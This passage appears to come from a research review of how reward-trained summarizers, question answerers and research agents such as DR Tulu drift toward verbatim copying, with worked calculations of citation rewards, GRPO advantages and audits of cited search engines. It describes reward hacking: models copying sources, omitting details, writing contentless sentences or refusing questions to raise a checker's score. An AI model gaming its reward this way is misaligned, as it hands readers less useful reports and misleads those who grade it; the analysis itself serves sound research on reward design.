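Preference training slightly increased copying in the smaller model and slightly reduced it in the larger one. Neither change was close to the 2019 jump, although this measure counts shared word pairs, not whole copied sentences.

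The people judging the summaries still mildly preferred copying when the summarizer was weak. Given two summaries from the smaller supervised model, researchers chose the one that copied more 62% of the time, and labelers did so 58% of the time. The researchers knew the task best, so their preference was probably not a lazy shortcut. Copying may have been a good sign of accuracy in a model that often reworded badly. For the larger model after preference training, labelers chose the summary that copied more only 53% of the time, which suggests that copying has less of an advantage once a model can reword accurately.

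The reward models also did more than match words. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which changes its meaning but keeps nearly all its words, the smaller reward model scored the original higher 93% of the time and the larger one 97%. Both were biased towards long summaries, however, and the policies learned to write close to the maximum length.

Better labeling may have prevented a return to copying, but the 2020 policies also started from supervised summarizers, and in 2019 a supervised start alone had cut copying on TL;DR from 71% to 6%. Stiennon and colleagues did not train a policy on the new labels without the supervised start, so their results can't separate the two causes.

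## Summarizers rewarded by an entailment classifier

An entailment classifier can replace the human labelers. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained summarizers using a classifier's score as the reward and measured how much the summaries copied. They noted that such a reward could lead the policy to copy the article or leave information out. Both happened to some degree, but copying increased only slightly, far less than in the 2019 preference-trained models.

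### The reward and the weight α

The summarizer was an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, already trained on human-written summaries. The classifier was another T5 model of that size. Most of the experiments used XSum, which pairs each BBC article with its own opening sentence as the summary. Earlier researchers had found that the rest of the article supports only about 20% of these sentences, so a model trained to imitate them learns to add unsupported details.

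The reward for a whole summary is

R = (1 − α) × log p − α × log(π ÷ ρ)

Here p is the classifier's probability that the article entails the summary. The second term is a KL penalty, with π and ρ as before. The classifier's term is added only at the end of the summary, because the classifier needs the complete text.

The weight α sets how much support the policy must gain to justify moving away from the starting model. Under this reward, the best policy gives each summary a probability proportional to ρ × p^((1 − α)/α). That is ρ × p⁹ at α = 0.1 and ρ × p⁴ at α = 0.2, the two values Roit and colleagues used.

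Suppose the classifier gives a copied summary 0.99 and an accurate rewording 0.95. At α = 0.1, training would raise the copy's probability relative to the rewording's by a factor of only (0.99 ÷ 0.95)⁹, or about 1.4. If the classifier gave the rewording 0.50, the factor would be about 470, or about 15 at α = 0.2. The incentive to copy therefore depends heavily on how confident the classifier is about accurate rewordings. If it is confident, copying can add very little reward, because log p cannot rise above zero.

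### More support and slightly more copying

The table gives the XSum results for the largest model. The last three columns show how often human raters said that the article supported everything in the summary (attribution), that the summary covered the important points (salience) and that it was concise.

| Model | Passed by the classifier | Coverage | Density | Words | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness |
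|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9% | 68.9% | 0.79 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 72.1% | 0.91 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 75.0% | 0.98 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

A 17.7-word summary copied in one piece would have a density of 17.7. A density of 0.98 with a coverage of 75% means that most of the shared fragments were single words. The routine Roit and colleagues used counts only matches that come in the same order as in the article, so it can miss phrases that a summary rearranges, but they scored all the models the same way.

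Coverage rose even though the policy used fewer of the article's words. The policy mostly dropped words, disproportionately ones that weren't in the article. Multiplying length by coverage gives about 15.0 shared words per summary before training and 13.3 after it at α = 0.1, while the number of words not in the article fell from about 6.7 to 4.4.

Changes in the α = 0.2 model's summaries support this. Roit and colleagues tracked its summaries of the same articles through training and examined 60 cases where the classifier's judgment changed, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had left out a detail, such as the grounds for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. These broader rewordings are accurate, and the reward encouraged them.

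The α = 0.2 model also sampled its summaries at a lower temperature, which makes a model stick to its likelier words, so α alone does not explain the difference between the two trained models. When Roit and colleagues varied both settings, a weaker KL penalty led to more support, higher coverage and shorter summaries. Copying longer fragments was not the best way to get a high score. CLIFF and FactPegasus, two smaller summarizers trained for faithfulness by other methods, had densities of 1.21 and 1.42, yet the classifier passed only 68% and 62% of their summaries.

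On Reddit posts from TL;DR, density rose from 3.86 to 4.14 and the share of summaries the classifier passed rose from 94.1% to 99.4%. When the same model summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles, density fell from 5.50 to 5.32 and the pass rate rose from 92.5% to 95.0%. These are weaker tests because the starting model already passed so often that copying could raise the rate only a little, and because the raters judged only XSum summaries.

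### What the classifier missed

At α = 0.1, the classifier passed 94.7% of the summaries and the raters accepted 56.6%, a gap of 38 points. The gap was already 37 points for the starting model, so training barely changed it. The classifier showed a gain of 31 points over the starting model, close to the raters' figure of 29. At α = 0.2, it overstated the gain, showing 19 points where the raters' figure was 12.

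The classifier was much less useful on the errors that remained, however, because training had removed errors it could detect and left many it could not. Of every 100 summaries from the α = 0.1 model, raters judged about 43 to be unsupported, and at least 38 of those must have passed the classifier. It therefore missed at least 88% of the unsupported summaries, compared with at least 50% for the starting model.

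The figures are rough because the raters saw only 100 articles. Roit and colleagues give a margin of 5.6 points for the 56.6%, but they calculate it as if the three ratings of each summary were independent. Counting each summary once would widen the margin to about 10 points, still far less than the gap. Some of the gap comes from a stricter standard, since the raters were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation.

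By majority vote, 39 of the 100 summaries were unsupported. In 28 of them, the policy had added a small detail such as a name, number, place or role. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier accepted such details because it had learned them during its own training. An overlap bias could also have contributed, since the rest of the sentence may match the article closely, but Roit and colleagues did not break the errors down by overlap.

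### What held copying down

As with the 2019 models, a supervised start probably made the KL penalty more effective against copying. On XSum, the starting model rarely reproduced more than a word or two in a row, so a copied sentence had a very low ρ. If the starting model were a million times less likely to write the copy than the rewording, even a factor of 470 would not make copying common. The same penalty would do much less to prevent copying if the starting model already copied freely. Roit and colleagues always began with a supervised summarizer, so their results can't show how much the supervised start and the penalty each contributed.

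Short outputs probably helped less directly. A single copied sentence would have satisfied the classifier, but leaving out a risky detail required a smaller change from the starting model. With a 220-million-parameter T5, the policy left out much more and wrote summaries half as long as the human-written ones.

An earlier paper, *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018), multiplied the entailment score by the summary's length relative to the human-written one, because very short sentences scored misleadingly well. It also used the human-written summary as the premise instead of the article, so copying an article sentence earned no reward unless the human summary implied it. With this reward, the share of four-word sequences in the summaries that did not appear in the article rose from 8.8% to 10.3%. A reward based on word overlap with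 the human summary had almost the same effect (10.2%), so entailment was probably not the cause.

### Longer answers

Longer texts give a policy more sentences to copy. Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, tuned a summarizer to rank model-written summaries of clinical notes and scientific papers by their similarity to a human-written one. The human-written summaries averaged between 205 and 416 tokens (words or parts of words). Copying, measured by density, rose from 3.1 to 3.5 on clinical notes, from 9.2 to 11.4 on chemistry papers and from 13.0 to 14.0 on biomedical papers. The ranking did not reward support. Adams and colleagues point to the model-written summaries as the reason, since these copied more than the human-written ones did. A policy that learns from its own outputs can thus drift towards copying even when no checker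 rewards support.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on longer answers in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They trained models with up to nine billion parameters to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B passed. They defined copy share as the share of an answer's words that lie in runs of at least five words taken from the passages.

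The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that call for answers of several sentences. The last column gives the share of the expected short answers that appeared in the text. DPO trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and here the answer with the higher reward was preferred.

| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Refusals | Expected answers included |
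|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward and KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward, KL penalty and copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 1.7% | 41.8% |
| DPO on pairs that copy equally | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 6.1% | 43.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the policy nearly doubled its copying and almost stopped writing. The penalty held copying at its original level, but the policy then refused more than twice as many questions. Subtracting points for copying made it refuse most questions. Even DPO on pairs of answers that copied almost equal shares of their text increased copying, so a preference for better-supported answers can alone lead a model to use more of its sources' wording.

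Writing sentences with little information was sometimes an easier way to score than copying. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the reward alone, ended up writing sentences such as "A film was made." The checker passed 99.8% of its sentences and the copy share was under 5%, but the answers included almost none of the expected information.

The KL penalty was also less reliable on the Llama models. Even with the penalty, the copy share averaged over five test sets rose from 38.0% to 41.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.3% to 49.4% for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Pham and colleagues argue that a larger penalty would not solve the problem, because the best possible policy at any penalty weight β still favours whatever raises the reward. A larger β would reduce the copying but also the gain in support.

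That argument shows that the penalty cannot remove the incentive, but not how much copying comes with a given gain in support. Pham and colleagues tried only one nonzero value of β. On XSum, Roit and colleagues doubled the share of summaries that raters accepted while increasing copying very little, perhaps because their starting model copied so little.

Much of the incentive to copy would remain even with an unbiased checker, because copied sentences contain fewer errors. In 131,087 sentences labeled by humans, Pham and colleagues found errors in 1.9% of those that were copied and 12.2% of the others. Among the uncopied sentences, the checker passed 91% of those in the third with wording closest to the passages and 75% of those in the third with wording furthest from them. Pham and colleagues treat this gap as bias in the checker, but the sentences further from the passages may also contain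 more real errors.

Their own method rewards a sentence only if it is not mostly copied, the passages support it, and the question alone does not. It also scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence no longer benefits from the good ones around it. Averaged over the five test sets, Qwen3.5-9B's copy share fell from 28% to 22%, and the number of supported sentences in its own words rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer. On one of the sets, human annotators found 24.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported, down from 33.2% before training. However, the method counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing, and nobody measured whether the new sentences combined several passages.

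Cited reports have many more sentences than these answers and usually have to cover a question in full. A reward for coverage would penalize refusing or writing only 14 words, which could leave copying as the most rewarding shortcut. The low copying on XSum is therefore weak evidence about long reports, especially if the policy starts from a general chat model that already takes more than a third of its words from the passages.

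### Training models to copy on purpose

Some researchers want summarizers to copy more. *BLooP* (2026) changes how a language model picks its next word so that it favours two-word sequences from the source. The resulting summaries contain fewer new phrases and are more faithful to the source, and human raters found them just as readable.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, used DPO to train models to prefer answers that copy heavily. They started from only 365 questions and their source passages. The table compares versions of Llama-3-8B. Accuracy is measured on FaithEval, where the passages contain false statements and an answer counts as correct if it matches the passage.

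| Model | Coverage | Density | FaithEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to use the passage | 0.55 | 2.7 | 67.1% |
| Canoe | 0.55 | 2.7 | 71.4% |
| Context-DPO | 0.63 | 4.2 | 80.2% |
| Trained to copy | 0.84 | 10.5 | 92.8% |

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) trained Canoe with reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks. Canoe copied no more than the prompted model, so training for faithfulness does not have to increase copying. Canoe also gained much less on this test than the model trained to copy.

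Copying explains only part of that model's lead. Long and colleagues had also added the correct answer to the end of the preferred responses, and without this step accuracy on another dataset often fell close to the untrained model's. Accuracy also fell when they kept this step but left the heavily copied responses out of the training data.

Training to copy helped more when a passage stated the answer. Long and colleagues split a set of biomedical questions by whether experts had agreed on the answer at once or had needed to negotiate. On the first kind, the training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75% to 87%. On the second, where the evidence was ambiguous or implicit, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose only from 49% to 51%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 46% to 45%. They explain that such questions may have no passage that settles the answer, so the model has nothing suitable to copy.

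## A research agent rewarded for its citations

Pham and colleagues gave their models the passages to write from, but a research agent has to find its own sources before writing its report.

DR Tulu is an open research agent with eight billion parameters. Shao and colleagues released it in November 2025 and published the work at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They describe DR Tulu's citation reward in enough detail to calculate how much reward copying would earn. They do not report how much the agent copied, so evidence for an incentive must come from the reward itself and from experiments on similar models.

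Shao and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a general language model. They first trained it to imitate about 16,000 research sessions, most of which GPT-5 had produced, and then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions. The agent can open web pages and search both the web and scientific papers. Searches return short passages called snippets, each with an ID. When the agent writes its report, it puts its claims inside tags that list the IDs of the snippets that should support them.

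The reward has four parts. The main one is a content score, which a language-model judge assigns using a list of criteria called rubrics. The others are for citations, searching and correct formatting.

### How the citation reward works

The calculation has five steps:

1. Software extracts the claims from the report, along with the snippets that each claim cites.
2. A judge reads each claim against all its cited snippets joined together and grades the support as full (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0).
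3. The judge also grades the joined snippets as relevant to the claim (1) or irrelevant (0).
4. The software combines the two grades into an F1 score for the claim, which is twice their product divided by their sum.
5. It averages the F1 scores over all the claims and adds a score for valid citations:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of citations that resolve

A citation resolves if its ID belongs to a snippet the agent retrieved. A claim without a citation scores 0 if the judge decides it needs one and 1 if not.

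A claim with relevant snippets and full support has an F1 of 1. With partial support, its F1 is (2 × 0.5 × 1) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. With no support or irrelevant snippets, it is 0. When every citation resolves, the formula therefore simplifies to

citation reward = 1 − 0.2a − 0.6b

where a is the share of claims with partial support and b is the share that score 0.

Joining the snippets avoids penalising claims that combine sources, but extra citations also carry no penalty as long as they resolve and the combined text stays relevant. An agent could cite many snippets for every claim to improve its chances of a higher reward.

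Shao and colleagues warn that copying can maximise citation precision, their name for the relevance grade. But relevance is probably easy to get without copying. The judge prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC*, which reuses this citation reward, accepts a snippet as relevant if it supports some key points of the statement, so a loose synthesis would usually pass. Copying would therefore help more with the support grade, where the judge has to decide between full and partial support.

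### An example with ten claims

Suppose a report makes ten claims, all with valid citations and relevant snippets. If the agent copies all ten from the snippets, the judge will probably grade them all as fully supported, and the reward is 1.00. If the agent instead writes four of them in its own words, combining several sources, and the judge grades those four as partly supported, the average F1 falls to (6 + 4 × 0.67) ÷ 10 = 0.87, and the reward falls to 0.92.

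The table adds some other ways of handling the same four claims.

| Report | Average F1 | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copied claims, all fully supported | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six fully supported, four partly supported | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Six fully supported, four graded as unsupported | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Six fully supported, four left out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six fully supported, four partly supported, ten more copied claims added | 0.93 | 0.96 |

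The agent can recover the lost 0.08 by leaving out the four claims, or half of it by adding ten copied sentences, but neither change improves the claims.

The lower grade is correct if the conclusion goes beyond the snippets, because they then support it only partially. The 0.08 is a bias only if the snippets fully support the conclusion and the judge marks it down for its wording. Leung and colleagues found that the judges they tested rejected some supported citations, though not necessarily for their wording. They did not test GPT-4.1-mini, DR Tulu's judge.

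The agent can also leave the citation off a synthesised sentence. The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* exempts a "summary following already cited claims" from citation, so a closing summary can score 1 without any support check. But the prompt requires a citation for comparisons, so a new comparison between two papers, which readers often want from a research report, still has to pass the check.

### Why a small gap can matter

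During training, the agent researches each question eight times. Researchers call each attempt a rollout. GRPO, the training algorithm, compares the eight rollouts with one another and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

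Suppose four of the eight reports are copied and score 1.00, the other four are synthesised and score 0.92, and all eight are equal on the rest of the reward. The average is 0.96 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the copied reports get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If the gap were 0.008 instead of 0.08, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

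In practice, the reports also differ in content. Suppose the rest of the reward has a standard deviation of 0.2 and doesn't depend on copying. Suppose also that the citation reward counts in full, since the paper doesn't give its weight in the total. The overall standard deviation is then √(0.2² + 0.04²), or about 0.204, and copied reports lead by 0.08 ÷ 0.204, or about 0.39 standard deviations.

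In a single group of eight, chance differences in content could easily hide that lead. But each training step covers 32 questions, or 256 reports. If half of the reports copied, the chance difference between the two halves would typically be about 0.12, less than a third of the lead. Chance differences also cancel out over many steps, while copying keeps its lead.

This calculation depends on some reports copying more than others, and at first few may have done so. In their prompt for the example sessions, Shao and colleagues told GPT-5 to "Synthesize, don't enumerate." Starting with supervised training on such examples could make copying rare, as it did for the summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019.

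A lower content score can also cancel the gain from copying. If a question has ten equally weighted rubrics and the two scores count equally, a report that misses one rubric loses 0.10, more than the 0.08 it would gain by copying. So copying raises the total score only if copied reports meet the rubrics about as well as synthesised ones.

The rubrics might reward copying. A language model writes the first rubrics for each question from search results, and 56% of these rubrics name a specific fact or item that the report should contain. An agent that finds the same documents can satisfy such a rubric by copying the right sentence. A rubric that required the report to explain how two findings relate would be harder to satisfy by copying.

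Pham and colleagues found the gap in real groups of eight answers, the same group size as in DR Tulu's training. They sampled the answers from four models before any training on the support reward. For every model and dataset they tried, answers that copied more tended to get higher rewards than other answers to the same question. Picking the highest-scoring answer of the eight always raised the average share of copied text.

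They also calculated how GRPO would treat each sentence. The algorithm gives every sentence the advantage of its whole answer, so a copied sentence becomes more or less likely along with the sentences around it. Excluding sentences with an advantage of zero, 72% of the copied sentences would have become more likely, compared with 75.5% of the informative, supported sentences in the model's own words and only 21% of the unsupported ones.

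A model writing in its own words cannot be sure which of these two kinds of sentence it will produce. When the two kinds are combined in proportion to how often each occurred, about 61% of the sentences would have become more likely. Copying therefore seems to have been an advantage mainly because it avoided the risk of writing an unsupported sentence.

### Rubrics that change during training

Fixed rubrics cannot cover every trick that a policy learns, so Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write new ones throughout training. At each step, it received the question, the eight rollouts and the existing rubrics, and looked for differences in quality that those rubrics did not capture. Positive rubrics describe strengths, and negative rubrics describe faults such as reward hacking.

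The judge grades a report on each rubric as 0, 0.5 or 1. The content score is the weighted sum of these grades divided by the total weight of the positive rubrics. If a report fully meets all four positive rubrics of weight 1 but also has the fault described in a negative rubric of weight −1, it scores (4 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75 instead of 1.00. This 0.25 penalty would easily outweigh a gain of 0.08 from copying.

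Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of behavior that negative rubrics can identify and suppress. GPT-4.1 could detect copying by comparing the final reports directly with the search results, since the rollouts included both.

The prompt for the judge that applies the rubrics contains the question, the response and one criterion, but not the snippets. If the criterion is that the report copies retrieved text, the judge has to guess from the style, unless the rubric quotes the copied passage. A polished sentence from a scientific abstract may look much like good original writing.

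The method for choosing rubrics adds another weakness. After each step, the software removes any new rubric on which all eight reports got the same grade, and keeps at most five of the rest, preferring those with the most varied grades. A rubric against copying can therefore remain while only some reports copy, but if all eight did, they would get the same grade on it and the software would delete it. Negative rubrics may be able to stop copying from spreading, but they would be much less useful once every report copied.

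In one variant, Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B instead of the GPT models to write the rubrics and judge the reports. Qwen3-8B's context window was too short, so they gave it only the final reports. Without the snippets to compare them with, it had little chance of spotting verbatim copying. After 1,000 steps, the variant still gained 4.4 points over the supervised model on the average of four benchmarks, compared with 5.7 points for the GPT version. These averages don't show whether the variant copied more as a result.

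The only measured demonstration of a negative rubric involves a different fault, irrelevant code. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on one request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (giving a language model retrieved documents to answer from). Some responses unexpectedly contained Python code. In one run, the only rubric was that the response should mention the first paper on the subject. In the other, GPT-4.1 could add rubrics, and it wrote negative ones against irrelevant code. Responses with code then became less common than in the first run.

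This shows that a negative rubric can suppress an unforeseen habit. But the model had no search tools in this experiment, so it had no retrieved text to copy. Suppressing copying would be a harder test because, unlike code, copying can be recognized only by someone who has the source.

### Training with and without the citation reward

Shao and colleagues turned off DR Tulu's citation reward after the first 650 of 4,000 training steps because it had stopped improving performance and its many calls to the judge slowed training. They turned it back on at step 3,350 for the rest of training because citation performance had dropped.

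The citation reward was on for about a third of the run, including the last 650 steps before the final model. That is enough time for a policy to change. The first 650 steps produced 650 × 256 = 166,400 reports, whereas in the run by Pham and colleagues without a KL penalty, most of the rise in Qwen3.5-9B's copying came in the first half of roughly 29,500 answers. DR Tulu's training did have a KL penalty, but its weight was 0.001, a fortieth of the weight that held Qwen3.5-9B's copying at its original level. However, DR Tulu's content score rewarded it for more than collecting supported sentences.

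Shao and colleagues also split the training at step 650 into two runs, one with the reward and one without, and continued both to step 1,300 with all other settings the same. The table gives the benchmark scores.

| | Health questions | Research questions | Scientific literature reviews | General research reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation reward on | 42.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
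| Citation reward off | 44.7 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubrics, not the citation reward, produced most of the agent's improvement. The comparison supports this conclusion for overall quality in this part of training. It cannot show how the citation reward affected the agent's writing, because both versions had already trained with it for 650 steps and neither result measures copying. The comparison may also have been too short to show an effect on citations, since the drop that led them to restore the reward came later in the main run.

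On the literature reviews, citation precision rose from 65.3% after supervised training to 90.5% by the end of training, and citation recall rose from 51.6% to 71.6%. These scores are consistent with the agent choosing better sources, leaving out doubtful claims or copying more.

Shao and colleagues measured a form of synthesis in a separate test of 47 questions about genetic diseases. A report passed if it contained at least one statement about how several sources relate, for example that they conflict, so it could copy everything else and still pass. DR Tulu did better than Qwen3-8B with the same search tools and was competitive with much larger systems.

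In one of its published answers from that test, about a variant of the gene CACNA1A, many points begin with a broad statement outside the citation tags, followed by several short tagged statements that each restate one source. This layout lets a report include synthesis while giving the judge simple claims to check. It also makes the report repetitive, and a reader who follows a citation finds support for the short restatement rather than for the broad statement. The paper lists only the titles of the cited sources, so readers cannot measure how closely the tagged statements follow the sources' wording.

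Another result gives some reason to suspect reward hacking. When Shao and colleagues skipped supervised training and started reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3-8B, the agent earned a higher training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks. They suggest the agent may have learned to satisfy the particular judge used in training. Copying could have contributed, but so could many other habits.

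DR Tulu's copying could be measured without new training, because Shao and colleagues have published both the final model and the version from before reinforcement learning. Anyone could run both on the same questions and measure the word overlap between each tagged claim and its snippets. Higher overlap in the final model would show that reinforcement learning had increased copying, but not whether the citation reward was responsible.

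### Other agents and their rewards

Pham and colleagues still provide the best direct measurements of copying after training on a support reward, although their models did no searching. Their results suggest that grading each claim separately, as DR Tulu's judge does, would not remove the incentive to copy. When they scored and reinforced each sentence separately, and only for support, all four models copied more on all five test sets than they had before training. Averaged over those sets, the copied share rose from 28% to 31% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 40% to 50% for Llama-3.2-3B.

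*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building agents, lists copying paper abstracts verbatim among the reward-hacking risks for research agents. It recommends plagiarism detection and a reward for novelty, but gives no data on how often the problem occurs.

Other rewards for agents depend less on whether each sentence matches its source. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains search agents with a judge, and the reward is the share of each question's rubrics that the agent satisfies. The judge checks whether the reasoning is complete, whether the sources support it and whether the pieces of evidence connect. An agent could still copy individual facts, but unconnected quotations should score poorly.

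*Proof-of-Use* (2025) targets agents that call search tools without using what they find. It rewards citations at each step of the reasoning and alters the evidence to test whether the agent's output changes. This would expose an agent that answered from memory and added citations afterwards, but not one that copied from its sources, because a copied sentence changes whenever its source does.

The reward in *ATTRICITE* (2026) does not depend on wording. Its four-billion-parameter agent reads a passage from a scientific paper with a citation missing and searches for the paper that the passage cited. The reward is 1 if the agent selects the right paper and 0 if it selects any other. Copying cannot raise this reward, but the method covers only finding the source, because the agent does not write a report.

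At the opposite extreme, *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) rewards word overlap directly. It trains models to answer questions about long texts in which the relevant passages are already labelled:

reward = accuracy + α × overlap with relevant passages − β × overlap with irrelevant passages

Accuracy is 1 or 0, and α and β weight the other two terms. The method builds on the finding that correct answers overlap more with relevant passages and less with irrelevant ones. Without the penalty, a model could earn the overlap reward by copying everything.

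That can be a sensible design when the goal is a correct final answer and the copied text is part of the intermediate work. In a research report, however, the text is the product. Even with the penalty, an agent would earn this reward for repeating the relevant passages, whether or not it drew any conclusion from them.

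## Search engines whose best-supported answers were the least useful

Copying can earn a policy more reward, but that matters to readers only if it makes the answers worse. Liu and colleagues found early evidence that it might when they audited four search engines in 2023 that answer in prose with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and stayed closest to its sources' wording, yet people rated its answers the least helpful.

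### The 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each engine, including old Google searches with a short factual answer and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. The 34 annotators passed a qualification test, and the researchers gave them personal feedback on their mistakes. The annotators first read each answer without its citations and rated its perceived utility, which was how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that it was helpful and informative. They then saw the citations and judged whether the cited pages supported each sentence.

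When a page supported a sentence, the annotators pasted in the fewest sentences from the page needed to show this. The researchers then compared the sentence with the pasted text using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that rises with the number of word sequences two texts share.

| Engine | BLEU | Citation precision | Citation recall | Perceived utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 44.1 | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
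| NeevaAI | 30.0 | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 22.3 | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 28.6 | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |
| Average | 31.3 | 74.5% | 51.5% | 4.50 |

Across the four engines, citation precision correlated with perceived utility at −0.96 and with BLEU at 0.80. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both figures. The cited page almost always supports a copied sentence, but the sentence may not answer the question.

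One of the All Souls questions asks whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Ordinary search results for it are mostly about biological evolution. Bing Chat copied statements about biology from such pages and cited them correctly, which was little help to someone asking about society.

The scores for the full set of All Souls questions follow the same pattern. Bing Chat's citation precision on them was 88.8%, almost the same as its overall figure, even though its utility fell to 4.15. YouChat's precision fell much further, to 51.1%, but its utility fell only to 4.53.

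### How much four engines can show

Four engines are very few for a correlation. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, their correlation in a random sample of four is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Chance alone would therefore produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.80, in either direction, 20% of the time, and one at least as strong as −0.96 about 4% of the time.

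The link between copying and precision also depends entirely on Bing Chat. Excluding it lowers the correlation between BLEU and precision from 0.80 to about −0.4. Although perplexity.ai reworded its sources the most, it slightly beat NeevaAI on precision, recall and utility.

The differences in utility are also small. Bing Chat's average was the lowest, but only 0.28 points below the highest, and all four averages lie in the top quarter of the scale. These differences are probably not due to chance, since with this many answers the standard error of each average is at most about 0.04.

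Whether the least useful answers were also the best supported depends on the measure. Citation precision covers only the citations an engine gives, while recall also counts sentences without citations. Bing Chat came third on recall. YouChat's recall was 11.1%, so its BLEU score describes only a small part of its text. YouChat's high utility came mostly from sentences without adequate citations, and the annotators could not see this when they rated the answers.

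Across the 12 types of question with published results, the engines' average precision and utility rise together, with a correlation of about 0.74, so accurate citations do not generally go with unhelpful answers. This is probably because easier questions lead to better pages and better answers. The inverse relationship appears only in comparisons between engines, where it is fairly consistent. Bing Chat had the highest precision on all 12 types and the lowest utility on nine.

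If copying caused the lower ratings, it should lower them most where no single page contains the answer. The results fit this prediction. Four of the sets consist of open-ended questions: the All Souls essays, debate topics, and two sets from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. On these, Bing Chat's utility was 0.30 to 0.40 points below the average of the other three engines. On Google searches with a short answer in Wikipedia, it was only 0.06 to 0.13 points below.

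This is better evidence for the copying explanation than the correlation of −0.96, but Bing Chat may have been weaker on open-ended questions for some other reason. Settling this would require varying how much an answer copies while keeping its sources and the underlying model the same.

### The same sources quoted, paraphrased and condensed

Worledge and colleagues did this in 2024 with 480 questions. GPT-4 first wrote an answer made up mostly of marked quotations from the sources. It then rewrote that answer in three ways:

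- **Paraphrased:** the same information in different words.
- **Condensed:** a shorter version that could leave things out and draw conclusions, but not add new claims.
- **Free:** a version that could also add information from outside the quotations.

For comparison, annotators also judged the raw source snippets, answers from Google Gemini, and answers that GPT-4 wrote without sources, to which Google software later added citations. They rated fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3, then checked the citations.

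| Answer | Average words | Sentences fully supported by their citations | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 1.33 |
| Condensed | 33 | 85% | 1.90 |
| Free | 38 | 76% | 1.75 |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 34 | 43% | 3.14 |
| Gemini | 48 | 17% | 1.00 |

(The support figures are calculated from the paper's counts of unsupported sentences. Its main text gives 15% for Gemini.)

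Fluency and perceived utility rose as the answers moved away from the sources' wording, as the explanation from the 2023 audit predicts. But citation precision hardly fell, staying between 95% and 100% for the quoted answers and all three rewrites. The standard was looser than in the audit, because a citation counted if it supported any claim in the sentence. Worledge and colleagues attribute the high precision to the model choosing its quotations first and then writing from them.

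They also report that perceived utility rose by more than 200% from the raw snippets to the GPT-4 answers with citations added afterwards. That is impossible on a scale from 1 to 3, so they must have rescaled the ratings. The gain also looks large because it is measured from snippets that averaged 236 words of unedited text. Only 19% to 31% of the quoted answers, depending on the type of question, fell short of the top rating for utility.

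On medical questions and questions that needed several steps of reasoning, condensed answers were more useful than quoted ones, but paraphrased answers were not. Paraphrasing helped more when the question asked for an explanation suitable for a third-grader, for whom the sources' vocabulary was too difficult.

One multi-step question asks whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The quoted and paraphrased answers both identify one director as Argentine and the other as British, but only the condensed answer says that the countries differ. Among quoted answers to multi-step questions, 52.5% of those that missed the top rating gave the premises without the conclusion. On medical questions the usual fault was excessive length, which affected 80% of the lower-rated answers.

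Some of the gain from condensing may come from brevity alone. Annotators were instructed to reward concise answers, and the condensed answers had just over half as many words as the quoted ones. Length matters less in the comparison between quoting and paraphrasing, because those answers were about equally long. That comparison suggests that a model that learned to reword source sentences one at a time would often be no more useful than one that quoted them.

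### What quotation gives a reader who checks

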